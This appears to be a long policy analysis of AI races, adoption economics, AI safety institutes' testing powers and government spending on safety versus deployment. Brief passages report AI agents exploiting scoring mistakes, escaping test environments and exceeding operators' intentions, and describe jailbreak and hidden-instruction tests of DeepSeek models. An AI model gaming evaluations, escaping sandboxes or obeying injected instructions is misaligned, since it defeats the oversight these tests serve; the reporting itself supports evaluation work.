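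Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three labs that divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and making models more capable. In the model, labs that race take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months and lower the chance to about 6 percent. If only one lab slowed to the pace set by that rule, its rivals would slow somewhat, but the chance of catastrophe would still be 57 percent.

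Gan's model takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so it shows how much coordination might help, not how likely a catastrophe is. If the risk from racing is 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent.

Gan's results also suggest that safety research can encourage speed. Raising safety research from 5 to 25 percent of each lab's computing power lowers the risk from 75 to 54 percent, while the labs put more computing power into capability research. If safety research becomes more productive, faster racing offsets 26 to 34 percent of the benefit. Safety research is still worth doing in the model, but a government that funds it without limiting the race would get less protection than it expected.

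In Gan's model, labs would slow down if they all published their findings immediately, because none could get ahead. This is compatible with the earlier result about information, because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn how strong their rivals are but not how to copy them. But real competition may discourage sharing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

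### How use could support safety work

A fault in a triage chatbot that affects one patient in 10,000 probably won't show up in a trial at a single clinic. Among a million patients, it would harm about 100. With that many cases, doctors could notice a pattern, researchers could study it, and injured people could sue or ask for new laws. Wide use also trains engineers who could later work as inspectors, and it may bring in tax revenue to pay them.

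Each of these steps can fail. Doctors may never link the injuries to the chatbot. The engineers may prefer better-paid jobs in industry, and the government may spend the tax revenue on more deployment. Even if every step works, people get hurt before anyone fixes the fault.

ChatGPT's history gives some support to both sides. After its release, the G7 drew up its code of conduct and, as Kraus recounts, Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its safety institute. Wide use seems to have drawn governments' attention to the risks, but it also set off a rush of investment, and France turned against strict rules for general-purpose models in the same period.

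South Korea shows that a government can pass an AI law without stopping rapid growth in AI use. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act in 2024, and in the second half of 2025 the share of its people using AI grew more than any other country's. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) credits national policy, models that had become much better at Korean, and a craze for AI images in the style of Studio Ghibli. Growth continued after the act took effect in January 2026. Because the act passed before the surge, heavy use can't have caused its passage.

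### Whether trust follows safeguards

Canada's government expects safety measures to build trust and so increase AI use. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a version of this idea as a race in which customers sometimes find out that a developer has ignored safety and refuse its product, so the developer earns nothing. Safety can be profitable in this model if customers find out often enough. *Radical Optionality* also accepts that frontier developers have strong reasons to avoid failures that would damage their reputation and lead to regulation.

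Survey figures fit the idea less well. Microsoft cites a 2025 survey by the communications firm Edelman that put trust in AI at about 67 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 32 percent in both the United States and Western Europe on average. Yet the EU members compared earlier score far better than the Emirates on written safeguards, so stronger safeguards don't go with higher trust in this comparison. Low trust doesn't prevent heavy use either. France, Ireland and Spain all have much higher shares of AI users than the United States.

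Microsoft attributes high trust in AI in the Emirates to results. The government appointed an AI minister in 2017, used AI in public services for years before ChatGPT, and let companies try new systems under supervision. This is plausible, but Microsoft sells AI and doesn't test the explanation against others. People in the Emirates may trust institutions more in general, or be less willing to criticise them in a survey. Using AI every day may also make people trust it, in which case high trust would be a result of deployment.

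If trust comes mainly from enthusiasm, a government has little need to earn it through safeguards until something goes wrong. The trust argument should then be strongest where people are suspicious of AI and the government wants them to use it, as in Canada. Surveys in one country before and after a new safety law or a well-known accident would be better evidence than a single comparison of the Emirates with the United States.

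### When slower adoption is better

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might prove very harmful. Some industries that adopt it won't be able to switch back. For instance, a clinic that has replaced its triage nurses with a chatbot can't quickly hire new ones if the chatbot proves dangerous. Waiting gives society time to learn, because each year without a disaster is evidence that a future one is less likely.

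In their model, an industry should adopt the new technology when:

αQ<sub>N</sub> − Q<sub>O</sub> > μλη × [Q<sub>O</sub>/(ρ − g<sub>O</sub>) − (α − δ)Q<sub>N</sub>/(ρ − g<sub>N</sub>)]

The left side is the immediate gain from switching. Q<sub>N</sub> and Q<sub>O</sub> are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the industry. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck with the new technology. μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is how quickly it would arrive, and η is the chance that the industry can't switch back. The brackets contain the long-run loss, which depends on the damage δ, the growth rates g<sub>N</sub> and g<sub>O</sub>, and the rate ρ at which people discount the future.

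Acemoglu and Lensman's example assumes a 20 percent chance of disaster, an average of 20 years before it happens if it is coming, and a 50 percent chance of getting stuck with the technology. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent. Applying their formula to the same numbers gives a wait of about 18 years for even the safest industries in the slower case and 9 in the faster one. Full adoption takes longer with faster growth because the technology's possible damage grows along with its abilities. But when the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

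In the model, companies adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes could correct this, and so could liability rules that make companies pay for more of the harm. A government could also let low-risk industries adopt AI freely while making high-risk ones wait.

The case for waiting depends heavily on the assumption that people learn about the technology at the same speed however many industries use it. If they learn mainly from use, waiting teaches them little and a limited trial becomes more attractive. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this, and also that early use might increase the danger. Another reply is to make adoption easier to undo, as the Toronto economist Joshua Gans (2024) recommends. For example, a clinic could keep some trained triage nurses, which would cost money but let it return to human triage.

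### How much to spend on reducing catastrophic risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumed that companies will build advanced AI and asked how much people should pay to make extinction less likely. The basic formula is:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

In this formula, s is the share of income to spend and δ is the risk of extinction. η is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 times a person's yearly consumption. With a 1 percent risk and an effectiveness of 0.01, s is about 1.8 percent of GDP.

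In Jones's full model, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk from AI is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for a decade. This assumes that the risk is 1 percent, that spending could at most halve it, and that spending one year's GDP would lower it to 0.75 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average was 8.1 percent, but the best amount was zero in a third of them, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. All of these figures leave out the lives of future generations.

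Jones treats society as a single person who both pays for safety and benefits from it. If a small country spent 8 percent of its GDP on safety, most of the people it protected would live abroad. Its government would therefore probably spend much less, even if it accepted all of Jones's numbers.

### Whether there is a trade-off

The Tony Blair Institute argues that there is no "necessary trade-off" between innovation and regulation, and compares AI rules to the contract law that markets need. Its argument is about well-designed rules, and governments may still face a trade-off in practice, as India did when companies objected to its approval requirement.

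In the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (September 2026), Daniel Castro argues that slowing AI progress could also slow safety research, because more capable AI gives researchers better tools for finding security holes, testing safeguards and studying how models work. Castro also sees no empirical basis for putting a number on the chance of extinction, which is a serious objection to any precise spending figure from Jones's model. But better tools only help if someone uses them for safety, and a developer in a close race may prefer to use them to build the next model. Castro himself calls for serious investment in testing, monitoring and accountability.

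Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability*, published in *Just Security*, that American states have a moral duty to protect people's safety unless Congress acts. The race models give one reason for such laws, because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead without making the world much safer. On this view, each company faces a trade-off between speed and safety that society as a whole does not. A rule that binds every company could remove much of that trade-off, though a single American state can bind only some of them.

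### What each explanation predicts

Some of these explanations could be true at the same time. They predict different events, which researchers could look for in budgets, draft laws and incident records.

| Explanation | What researchers should observe |
|---|---|
| Countries compete for investment | Governments loosen rules after a neighbour does, or after a company threatens to leave |
| Officials are scarce | Safety teams lose staff when a new adoption programme starts |
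| Companies resist rules | Drafts get weaker as the companies they affect spend more on lobbying |
| Harm falls abroad | Builders' laws protect people at home better than foreign users |
| Developers race | Developers spend less time on safety tests when a rival is close |
| Use reveals faults | Fault reports increase with use, and repairs or new research follow |
| Victims demand protection | New rules follow accidents, and come sooner where more people use the product |
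| Use builds expertise and revenue | Safety budgets and staff grow at least as fast as spending on deployment |
| Trust is worth protecting | Trust and use rise after a new safeguard and fall after an accident |

The race prediction needs the most care because the theory and the experiment differ on which competitors take more risks. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts its safety level as its lead shrinks. In the experiment, players who had fallen behind took more risks. If developers published how long they tested each model before release, those records could show which pattern is more common.

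## How AI safety institutes test models and what powers they have

Developers test their own models before release, and AI safety institutes test some of them again for governments. Most institutes can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and they can't block its release if the results are bad. Britain and the United States set up the first two institutes in November 2023. Singapore followed in 2024, but the United Arab Emirates still has no close equivalent.

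### From an access agreement to a published result

An institute can test an open-weight model without permission because anyone can download it, but it needs an agreement with the developer to test other frontier models. Britain's AI Security Institute has agreements with the major frontier developers, according to DSIT, the science ministry that ran it until July 2026. The American centre reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

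An agreement to test a model leaves open how much access the testers get. If they use the same interface as paying customers, the model will refuse many dangerous requests, and they will learn mainly how well the refusals work. To find out what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals, they need a version without safeguards. They also need access before release, but in spring 2024 many developers had still not given it to the institutes, and Meta's Nick Clegg said companies were waiting for Britain and the United States to agree on common procedures.

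The institute then decides which risks to test. The American centre concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Governments have good reason to start with these risks, because the possible harm is very large and their security agencies know things about weapons that developers don't. But these tests leave out most of what goes wrong in ordinary use, such as a triage chatbot's mistakes.

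To test a model's hacking ability, the staff build a practice network with known weaknesses, give the model the tools a human hacker would use, and let it attempt the same task many times. This work requires people who understand both AI and computer security, and developers can usually pay them more than a government can. DSIT says the British institute has more than 100 technical staff. In 2024 the institute released Inspect, free software for running such tests, which testers in other countries now use.

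Test results depend heavily on how much computing power the model is given. A model with more time to think and more attempts will solve more tasks, so a low-budget test can make a dangerous model look harmless. The British institute warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

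Rare faults are particularly expensive to find. If a model does something dangerous in a share p of its runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault at least once, testers need about 3/p runs, where p is the probability that the fault appears in a single run. For a fault that appears once in 10,000 runs, they need about 30,000. If each run cost $10, the search would cost $300,000. The American centre could pay for 33 such searches a year if it spent its whole regular budget of $10 million on them.

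AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own using software tools, are even harder to test. An agent may look up the answer online or exploit a mistake in the scoring, which makes its score a poor measure of its ability. It may also escape the test environment. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by Britain's AI minister, described several agents that had gone beyond what their operators intended that summer. The AI Security Institute had itself reported one of the incidents.

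Testing a model before release lets the developer fix problems that the testers find. Testing afterwards allows more time and can draw on evidence from real use, but by then the model may have hurt someone, and a developer can't recall an open-weight model that people have already copied. Testers usually get only a short time with a model before release. Under a June 2026 executive order, the American government asks developers of the most capable models for up to 30 days of access to each model before they release it to selected partners.

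An institute's test probably has its most direct effect when the institute reports its findings to the developer. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compares the safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT 5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable. Both companies' documents list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found but none from the American centre. Developers choose what goes into these documents, so the American centre may have found problems that they left out.

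An institute also briefs its own government, which can ignore the findings. It may also publish them, which lets others, such as hospitals and foreign governments, use them. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the American centre to pause its public reports while they carried out the new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. Congress began asking about the pause in August. By November the centre had still not resumed publishing, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its website does carry an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in mid-June. The assessment either came out just before the pause or was an exception to it.

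Over time, institutes turn their testing methods into standards so that different companies' results can be compared. NIST has long done this in other industries, but its AI standards are voluntary, and models may change faster than committees can agree on how to test them.

### What the published tests found

The British institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. Its best-known series tracks the length of hacking tasks that a model can reliably complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Narayan, the institute found that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024 and that the newest models were well above the trend. At that rate, the length would grow about 5.3 times in a year, for example from one hour to more than five.

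Practice networks usually lack alert defenders, so these figures may overstate how well a model would do against a well-guarded bank. The figures also mean the institute has to keep writing longer tasks and paying for longer runs. But DSIT planned to cut the institute's budget by 9 percent before inflation, from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million a year until 2029/30.

In its most detailed public test, in September 2025, the American centre ran three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, through 19 sets of tasks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When the centre used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for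 the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work.

The centre has an interest in the outcome, because its official tasks include ensuring American dominance of international AI standards. But DeepSeek's models are open to download, so other researchers can repeat the tests, and small choices in test design are unlikely to explain gaps this large. The evaluation has helped the centre politically. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, cites it while arguing that the ability to evaluate frontier AI will become more important as more industries adopt it. Support for government testing therefore isn't confined to the administration's opponents.

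Institutes also test models together. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of institutes, and Kenya joined later. In one joint exercise, whose results they published in 2025, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy violations, violent crime, non-violent crime, theft of intellectual property, and jailbreaks. Both human reviewers and an AI model judged the answers. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the AI model's judgments didn't always match the human reviewers'.

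Singapore led this exercise, which could reveal faults that an American developer working mostly in English would miss. For example, some patients using a triage chatbot at a Singapore clinic will describe their symptoms in Malay. In July 2025 the members then tested agents on leaks of sensitive information and on cybersecurity. The members run these exercises mainly to improve the tests, so the results are a poor guide to which model is safest.

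In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain's institute as coordinator. The new name describes the members' shared work more accurately, since they compare measurement methods and don't set safety rules. It also leaves out the word "safety", which Britain and the United States had already dropped from their own institutes' names. Leaving it out may have made it easier for the American government to stay in the network.

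### The institutes compared

| Body | Start | Home in government | Staff | Budget | Own powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | Cabinet Office | Over 100 technical staff | £60 million a year | None |
| United States | November 2023 | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Less than a third of Britain's | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan over two years | None |
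| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | About 23 | – | None |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University, with the digital regulator | – | S$10 million a year | None |
| EU AI Office | May 2024 | European Commission | – | – | Can demand documents, test models, require changes and impose fines |
| South Korea | November 2024 | A state electronics research institute | At least 30 planned | 10 to 20 billion won a year planned | None |
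| Canada | November 2024 | ISED | – | C$50 million over five years | None |
| India | January 2025 (announced) | Electronics and IT ministry | Spread across partner institutions | Up to 200 million rupees at first | None |
| Australia | November 2025 (announced) | Industry department | – | A$29.9 million over four years | None |

A dash means there is no reliable figure. The ratio between the British and American budgets depends on whether the loan is included. ABC News excludes it and puts the British budget at about eight times the American one, while Transformer includes it and gets almost six times.

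At rough exchange rates, Singapore spends about $1.30 per resident on its institute each year, Britain about $1.20, Canada and Australia less than 20 cents each, and the United States 3 cents, or 4 with the loan. Of these five countries, Singapore has the most AI users and the United States builds the strongest models. An institute's total budget matters more for what it can do, though, because testing a frontier model costs the same in a small country as in a large one. Singapore's yearly budget is about $8 million, a tenth of Britain's.

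Britain and the United States have published the most tests of their own. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, Australia and the EU have taken part in the network's joint tests. Australia did so before its institute existed. India's government chose to have its institute work on standards and identify risks, with no role in regulation.

China is outside the network. Its nearest equivalent to a safety institute is the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which co-led the World Internet Conference assessment of 24 countries. The Cyberspace Administration of China, rather than the institute, has the power to keep a chatbot from the public, and it requires developers to pass a security assessment and register their services. The United Arab Emirates has government councils that set AI and cybersecurity policy, but no public body known for testing frontier models. This adds to the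 evidence that its safeguards are weak for how much it uses AI, though the models it relies on have often been tested in Britain or the United States.

Countries do less testing than the number of institutes suggests. The World Internet Conference found that most of the 24 countries were relatively well prepared in their institutions but weaker in technical evaluation and in checking whether companies comply. After announcing an institute, a government may need years to hire people who can test a frontier model.

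### Why "safety" left the names

Britain renamed its institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would now concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* lists the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre among its partners. Observers took the change to mean that the institute would no longer work on issues such as bias and freedom of speech.

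In practice, the institute's work narrowed less than that suggests and still covered subjects outside security in the usual sense. In December 2025 it published research on how chatbots persuade people about politics, which found that training a model to be more persuasive made it less accurate. It also reported that nearly one in ten people in Britain used AI for emotional support every week.

The American change was more political. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) describes an early draft plan that kept "safety" in the name and left the duties largely the same. In June 2025 the government instead chose the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said national security had been used as a pretext for regulation for too long. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the centre would still test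 models, but would now also assess foreign systems and guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. That last task would make it awkward for the centre to recommend strict rules at home.

The centre's list of tasks hardly changed when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in October 2026. It got the new name because the Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence".

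Changes in staff and reporting lines have probably affected the centre's work more than either of its names. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026), and since then the director of NIST has also run the centre. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked staff to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry, while others think a closer link to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

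In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and moved the British institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute now belongs to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also houses a new AI Taskforce. The taskforce's job includes expanding the use of AI in the public sector, according to the government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The institute can now warn the prime minister quickly, but the office it belongs to has promised to increase AI use.

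### Access by consent and access by law

The main criticism of voluntary testing is that it can fail when it matters most. A developer in a close race has the strongest reason to refuse a test, or to release a model before testing is finished. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, points out that the institute is not a regulator. Cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will get access to a model before release, or that any action will follow if it and the company disagree about whether the model is safe. The MPs found ten gaps in British law, including the lack of a legal right to examine models and of a power to halt deployment.

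A common reply is that the institutes know more than the regulators because they have no powers. Researchers join to do research, and companies share early models because the institutes can't fine them. A company that feared punishment might hand over only what the law required and have its lawyers answer the questions.

Events in the United States in 2026 count against simple versions of both views. The government can block a model. According to Transformer, it imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable and delayed GPT 5.6 before approving it. The American centre, which has some of the best technical staff in Washington, played only a small part. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline, but Transformer concludes that the centre's findings had little influence on the decision, which was shaped mostly by presidential advisers and business leaders. A lack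 of power to block models was therefore not the whole problem, since the government had that power and used it without relying much on its own experts. The centre's expertise also gave it little influence, because nobody had to take its findings into account.

Under the June 2026 executive order, the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, helps set the tests of models' hacking ability and decides which models meet the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same agency sets the standard and applies it, and that the threshold is classified, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It recommends giving the assessments to government-funded research centres that take no money from developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The order's accompanying framework for companies is voluntary,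 and the White House had not published it in September, a month after finishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The EU's AI Office comes closest to combining testing with legal force. It can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. These enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how the office will use them. The office doesn't approve models in advance, so a dangerous model could be on sale before it acts. In July 2026 the Commission began a large recruitment drive for the office, which suggests that the argument about expertise has some merit. Prabhakar and colleagues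 note that EU enforcement is divided between the office, the rest of the Commission and national authorities, and depends on all of them having enough capacity.

The British MPs want laws to close the gaps, but most frontier developers are American or Chinese. A British law could keep a model off the British market, but it couldn't stop the developer from training it or releasing it elsewhere. A developer might also launch later in Britain, which would slow deployment without making the model safer for the rest of the world.

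A legal right of access to models is a smaller step than a power to block their release. It would deal with companies that refuse testing outright, and the institute could leave release decisions to a separate regulator. But companies would know that the findings were going to the regulator and might become less open with the testers. It is unclear how much less open they would be, and the EU's experience over the next few years should be the best evidence.

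Proposals in Congress have so far mostly aimed to preserve the American centre. One bill would write its role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. An earlier draft would have authorised $100 million and tasked the centre with licensing private auditors of AI models. Even that draft would have required developers to hire an auditor but not to follow its advice.

### Whether an institute can help AI spread

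Lutnick has described the American centre as a service to buyers. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him as saying that people want somewhere to ask whether anyone has checked a model and whether it is safe, and that the government would not regulate it. The British MPs, like Canada's government, expect safeguards to help AI spread by building trust. The MPs also think Britain could earn money by exporting AI assurance, meaning independent testing and certification.

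An AI safety institute would find it hard to certify a model honestly, because its tests cover the model and not the products built on it. When a clinic buys a medical chatbot, for example, the software firm has added its own instructions and medical data, and the developer may replace the underlying model a few months later. A government certificate might also lead the clinic to check the chatbot less carefully.

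Certification could also compromise the tests. If a government has promised to spread AI through its public services, a model that fails certification would embarrass it, and the institute's staff would know that. Britain already has some of this problem. At about the time it renamed its institute, it signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's AI in public services, so the government was both testing Anthropic's models and a potential customer for them.

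Singapore keeps companies' testing of their own AI systems somewhat separate from the research done at its university-based safety institute. Since 2022, its digital regulator has offered AI Verify, a voluntary toolkit that companies can use for this testing. The toolkit suits a country where most companies use models built elsewhere, because it tests the systems they run. Like other voluntary schemes, it is likely to attract the more careful companies first.

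If its government allowed it, an AI institute could also publish scores that let buyers compare AI models, as crash ratings do for cars. According to ABC News, American government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and use it to set national standards. Buyers can compare the ratings without the government having to declare any car safe. For the clinic, the most useful score would come from testing the finished chatbot on patients' own descriptions of their symptoms. A medical regulator is better placed to require that test than an institute that specialises in cyberattacks.

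## How much governments spend on safety research and on deployment

In every country whose budget allows a comparison, the government spends much less on AI safety than on building and deploying AI. Britain's spending on safety is about 14% of what it spends on the rest of its AI programme. The figure is about 5% in Singapore, 2% in Canada and well under 1% in South Korea. For the United States, it ranges from 0.2% to 26%, depending on what is counted. A low percentage doesn't prove that a government is neglecting safety, since supplying AI to a whole health service costs more than studying it, and a country can use safety research that others paid for.

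### How governments pay

Besides running institutes, governments can fund safety research most directly through grants. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. It began in July 2025 with £15 million, a week after the White House called for similar funding, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The fund had grown to £27 million by the time the institute announced the first 60 grants. The project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Another grant went to economists at Yale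 and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI under control.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Fewer than one applicant in 13 received one, which suggests that funding may be scarcer than good ideas, though some of the rejected proposals were presumably weak. The institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It expects to offer other academic grants, but it's hard to build a research team with funding that may not be repeated.

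Governments can also pay for fellowships, which support a person rather than a project, or give researchers time on public computers. The American advocacy group ARI reports $30 million in new funding for the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and students shared computing power and data. Such computers are not reserved for safety researchers, so the budget doesn't show how much of the money supports safety.

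A government could also attach conditions to its subsidies. Britain has set aside up to £500 million for its Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. If Britain required those companies to spend 5 percent of that money on safety research, up to £25 million would go to safety, nearly as much as the Alignment Project's total funding.

Governments support deployment through more channels than safety research. They buy AI for their own offices, subsidise computing for companies, train workers, invest in start-ups and run competitions, such as the one described in the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. Tax relief for companies that adopt AI is harder to count, because the cost is revenue that the government never collects. The figures below leave it out, so they probably understate support for deployment.

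### What Britain spends

Britain has unusually clear figures. In its June 2025 spending review, the UK government set aside just over £2 billion for AI over the four financial years to March 2030. The AI Security Institute gets £240 million of this, the Sovereign AI Unit gets up to £500 million, and £48 million goes to university courses and scholarships. Most of the remaining £1.2 billion or so pays for a twentyfold expansion of public computing for researchers and start-ups, and some goes to an AI Adoption Fund.

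That makes £60 million a year for safety and about £440 million for everything else, or about £14 for safety for every £100 that goes to the rest. Much of the £440 million helps people build AI rather than use it, so the ratio of safety to deployment alone would be higher. But the government also set aside up to £1.9 billion for digital public services, which includes AI tools for officials along with a lot of ordinary software. Adding all of that lowers the ratio to £7 for every £100.

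The October 2026 budget package includes another £120 million for the institute and £60 million for investing in British AI companies, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement doesn't give a period for the £120 million, but if it were spread evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute's funding would rise from £60 million to £100 million a year, more than reversing the cut planned earlier.

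The rest of the package is harder to classify. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) describes it as largely defence against health and security threats from AI. It includes £165 million for biosecurity, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £130 million for cyber defences that also use AI. These projects protect people from the misuse of AI, but they also deploy it.

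| What the comparison includes | Safety spending per £100 of other AI spending |
|---|---|
| 2025 spending review | £14 |
| Spending review plus digital public services | £7 |
| Spending review plus the institute and company money from October 2026 | £20 |
| The same, with biosecurity and cyber defence as safety | £36 |
| The same, with biosecurity and cyber defence as deployment | £17 |
| Four years of safety spending against one year of the rest | £55 |
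| Spending review plus one private data centre campus | £2 |

The last two rows show common mistakes. Governments often announce totals for several years, and comparing one with a yearly figure makes safety spending look four times as large as it is. The private campus is a £10 billion project in South Wales by the American company Vantage Data Centers, reported in Tech.eu's *UK government announces billions of pounds of AI investment* (2025). Counting it as national spending makes Britain's safety effort look tiny, but the government isn't paying the £10 billion, and some of the customers may be abroad. A fair count would also include what private companies spend on safety.

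UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years. According to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, this includes work that UKRI does for the science ministry, so adding it to the £2 billion would count some of the money twice.

### Five countries compared

The next table gives yearly amounts in US dollars at rough exchange rates. For Britain, it uses the rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts £120 million to $161 million. The exchange rates don't affect the ratios.

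| Country | Safety, per year | Building and deploying AI, per year | Safety per 100 of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | $80 million | $590 million | 14 |
| Singapore | $8 million | $160 million | 5 |
| Canada | $7 million | $340 million | 2 |
| United States | $10–55 million | $810 million | 1–7 |
| South Korea | $7–14 million | $7 billion | 0.1–0.2 |

For Singapore, Canada and South Korea, the safety column contains only the budget of each country's institute, so the true ratios are higher if universities get other safety grants. Singapore's other spending is the S$1 billion its government promised in 2024 for computing, talent and industry over five years. Canada's comes from a C$2.4 billion package in its 2024 budget, which was mostly for computing. South Korea's is the 10.1 trillion won its government proposed for AI in 2026, about three times the previous year's amount. Only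 about a quarter of that was for using AI in industry, public services and daily life, but South Korea's ratio is below 1 even if only that quarter is counted.

The American row compares safety spending with federal agencies' AI purchases in 2024, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts at $810 million. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* reports that Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026, including up to $10 million for the testing centre. The $10 million is too narrow a measure of safety research, and the $55 million is probably too broad because NIST also measures AI for reasons unrelated to safety.

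The Department of Defense accounted for 74 percent of the $810 million. The other federal agencies spent about $210 million, and counting only their spending puts the ratio between 5 and 26. The government also gave out $5.05 billion in AI-related grants in 2024, mainly through its health department and the National Science Foundation. Adding these grants to the $810 million lowers the ratio to between 0.2 and 0.9.

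Some of those grants must have paid for safety research, but Stanford HAI doesn't report it separately. If safety research received just 1 percent of the money, that would be about $50 million, five times the testing centre's budget. The total is also uncertain. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts only about $3.3 billion of non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025. A breakdown of American grants by topic would therefore improve the comparison more than better figures for the testing centre.

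Counting only purchases makes the comparison between Britain and the United States more like-for-like. British public bodies signed AI contracts worth up to $454 million in 2024. Britain's $80 million for safety is 18 percent of that, compared with 1 to 7 percent in the United States. Stanford HAI warns that British contracts often state a maximum rather than the amount spent, so the gap between the two countries may be wider.

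Headline totals can also rank countries differently from yearly spending. Canada's C$50 million is worth more than three times America's $10 million, but it covers five years and comes to about $7 million a year. *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, criticized the American institute's funding as too low. It acknowledged that yearly figures would move the United States up to "middling at best", but argued that a country investing so much in AI should do better.

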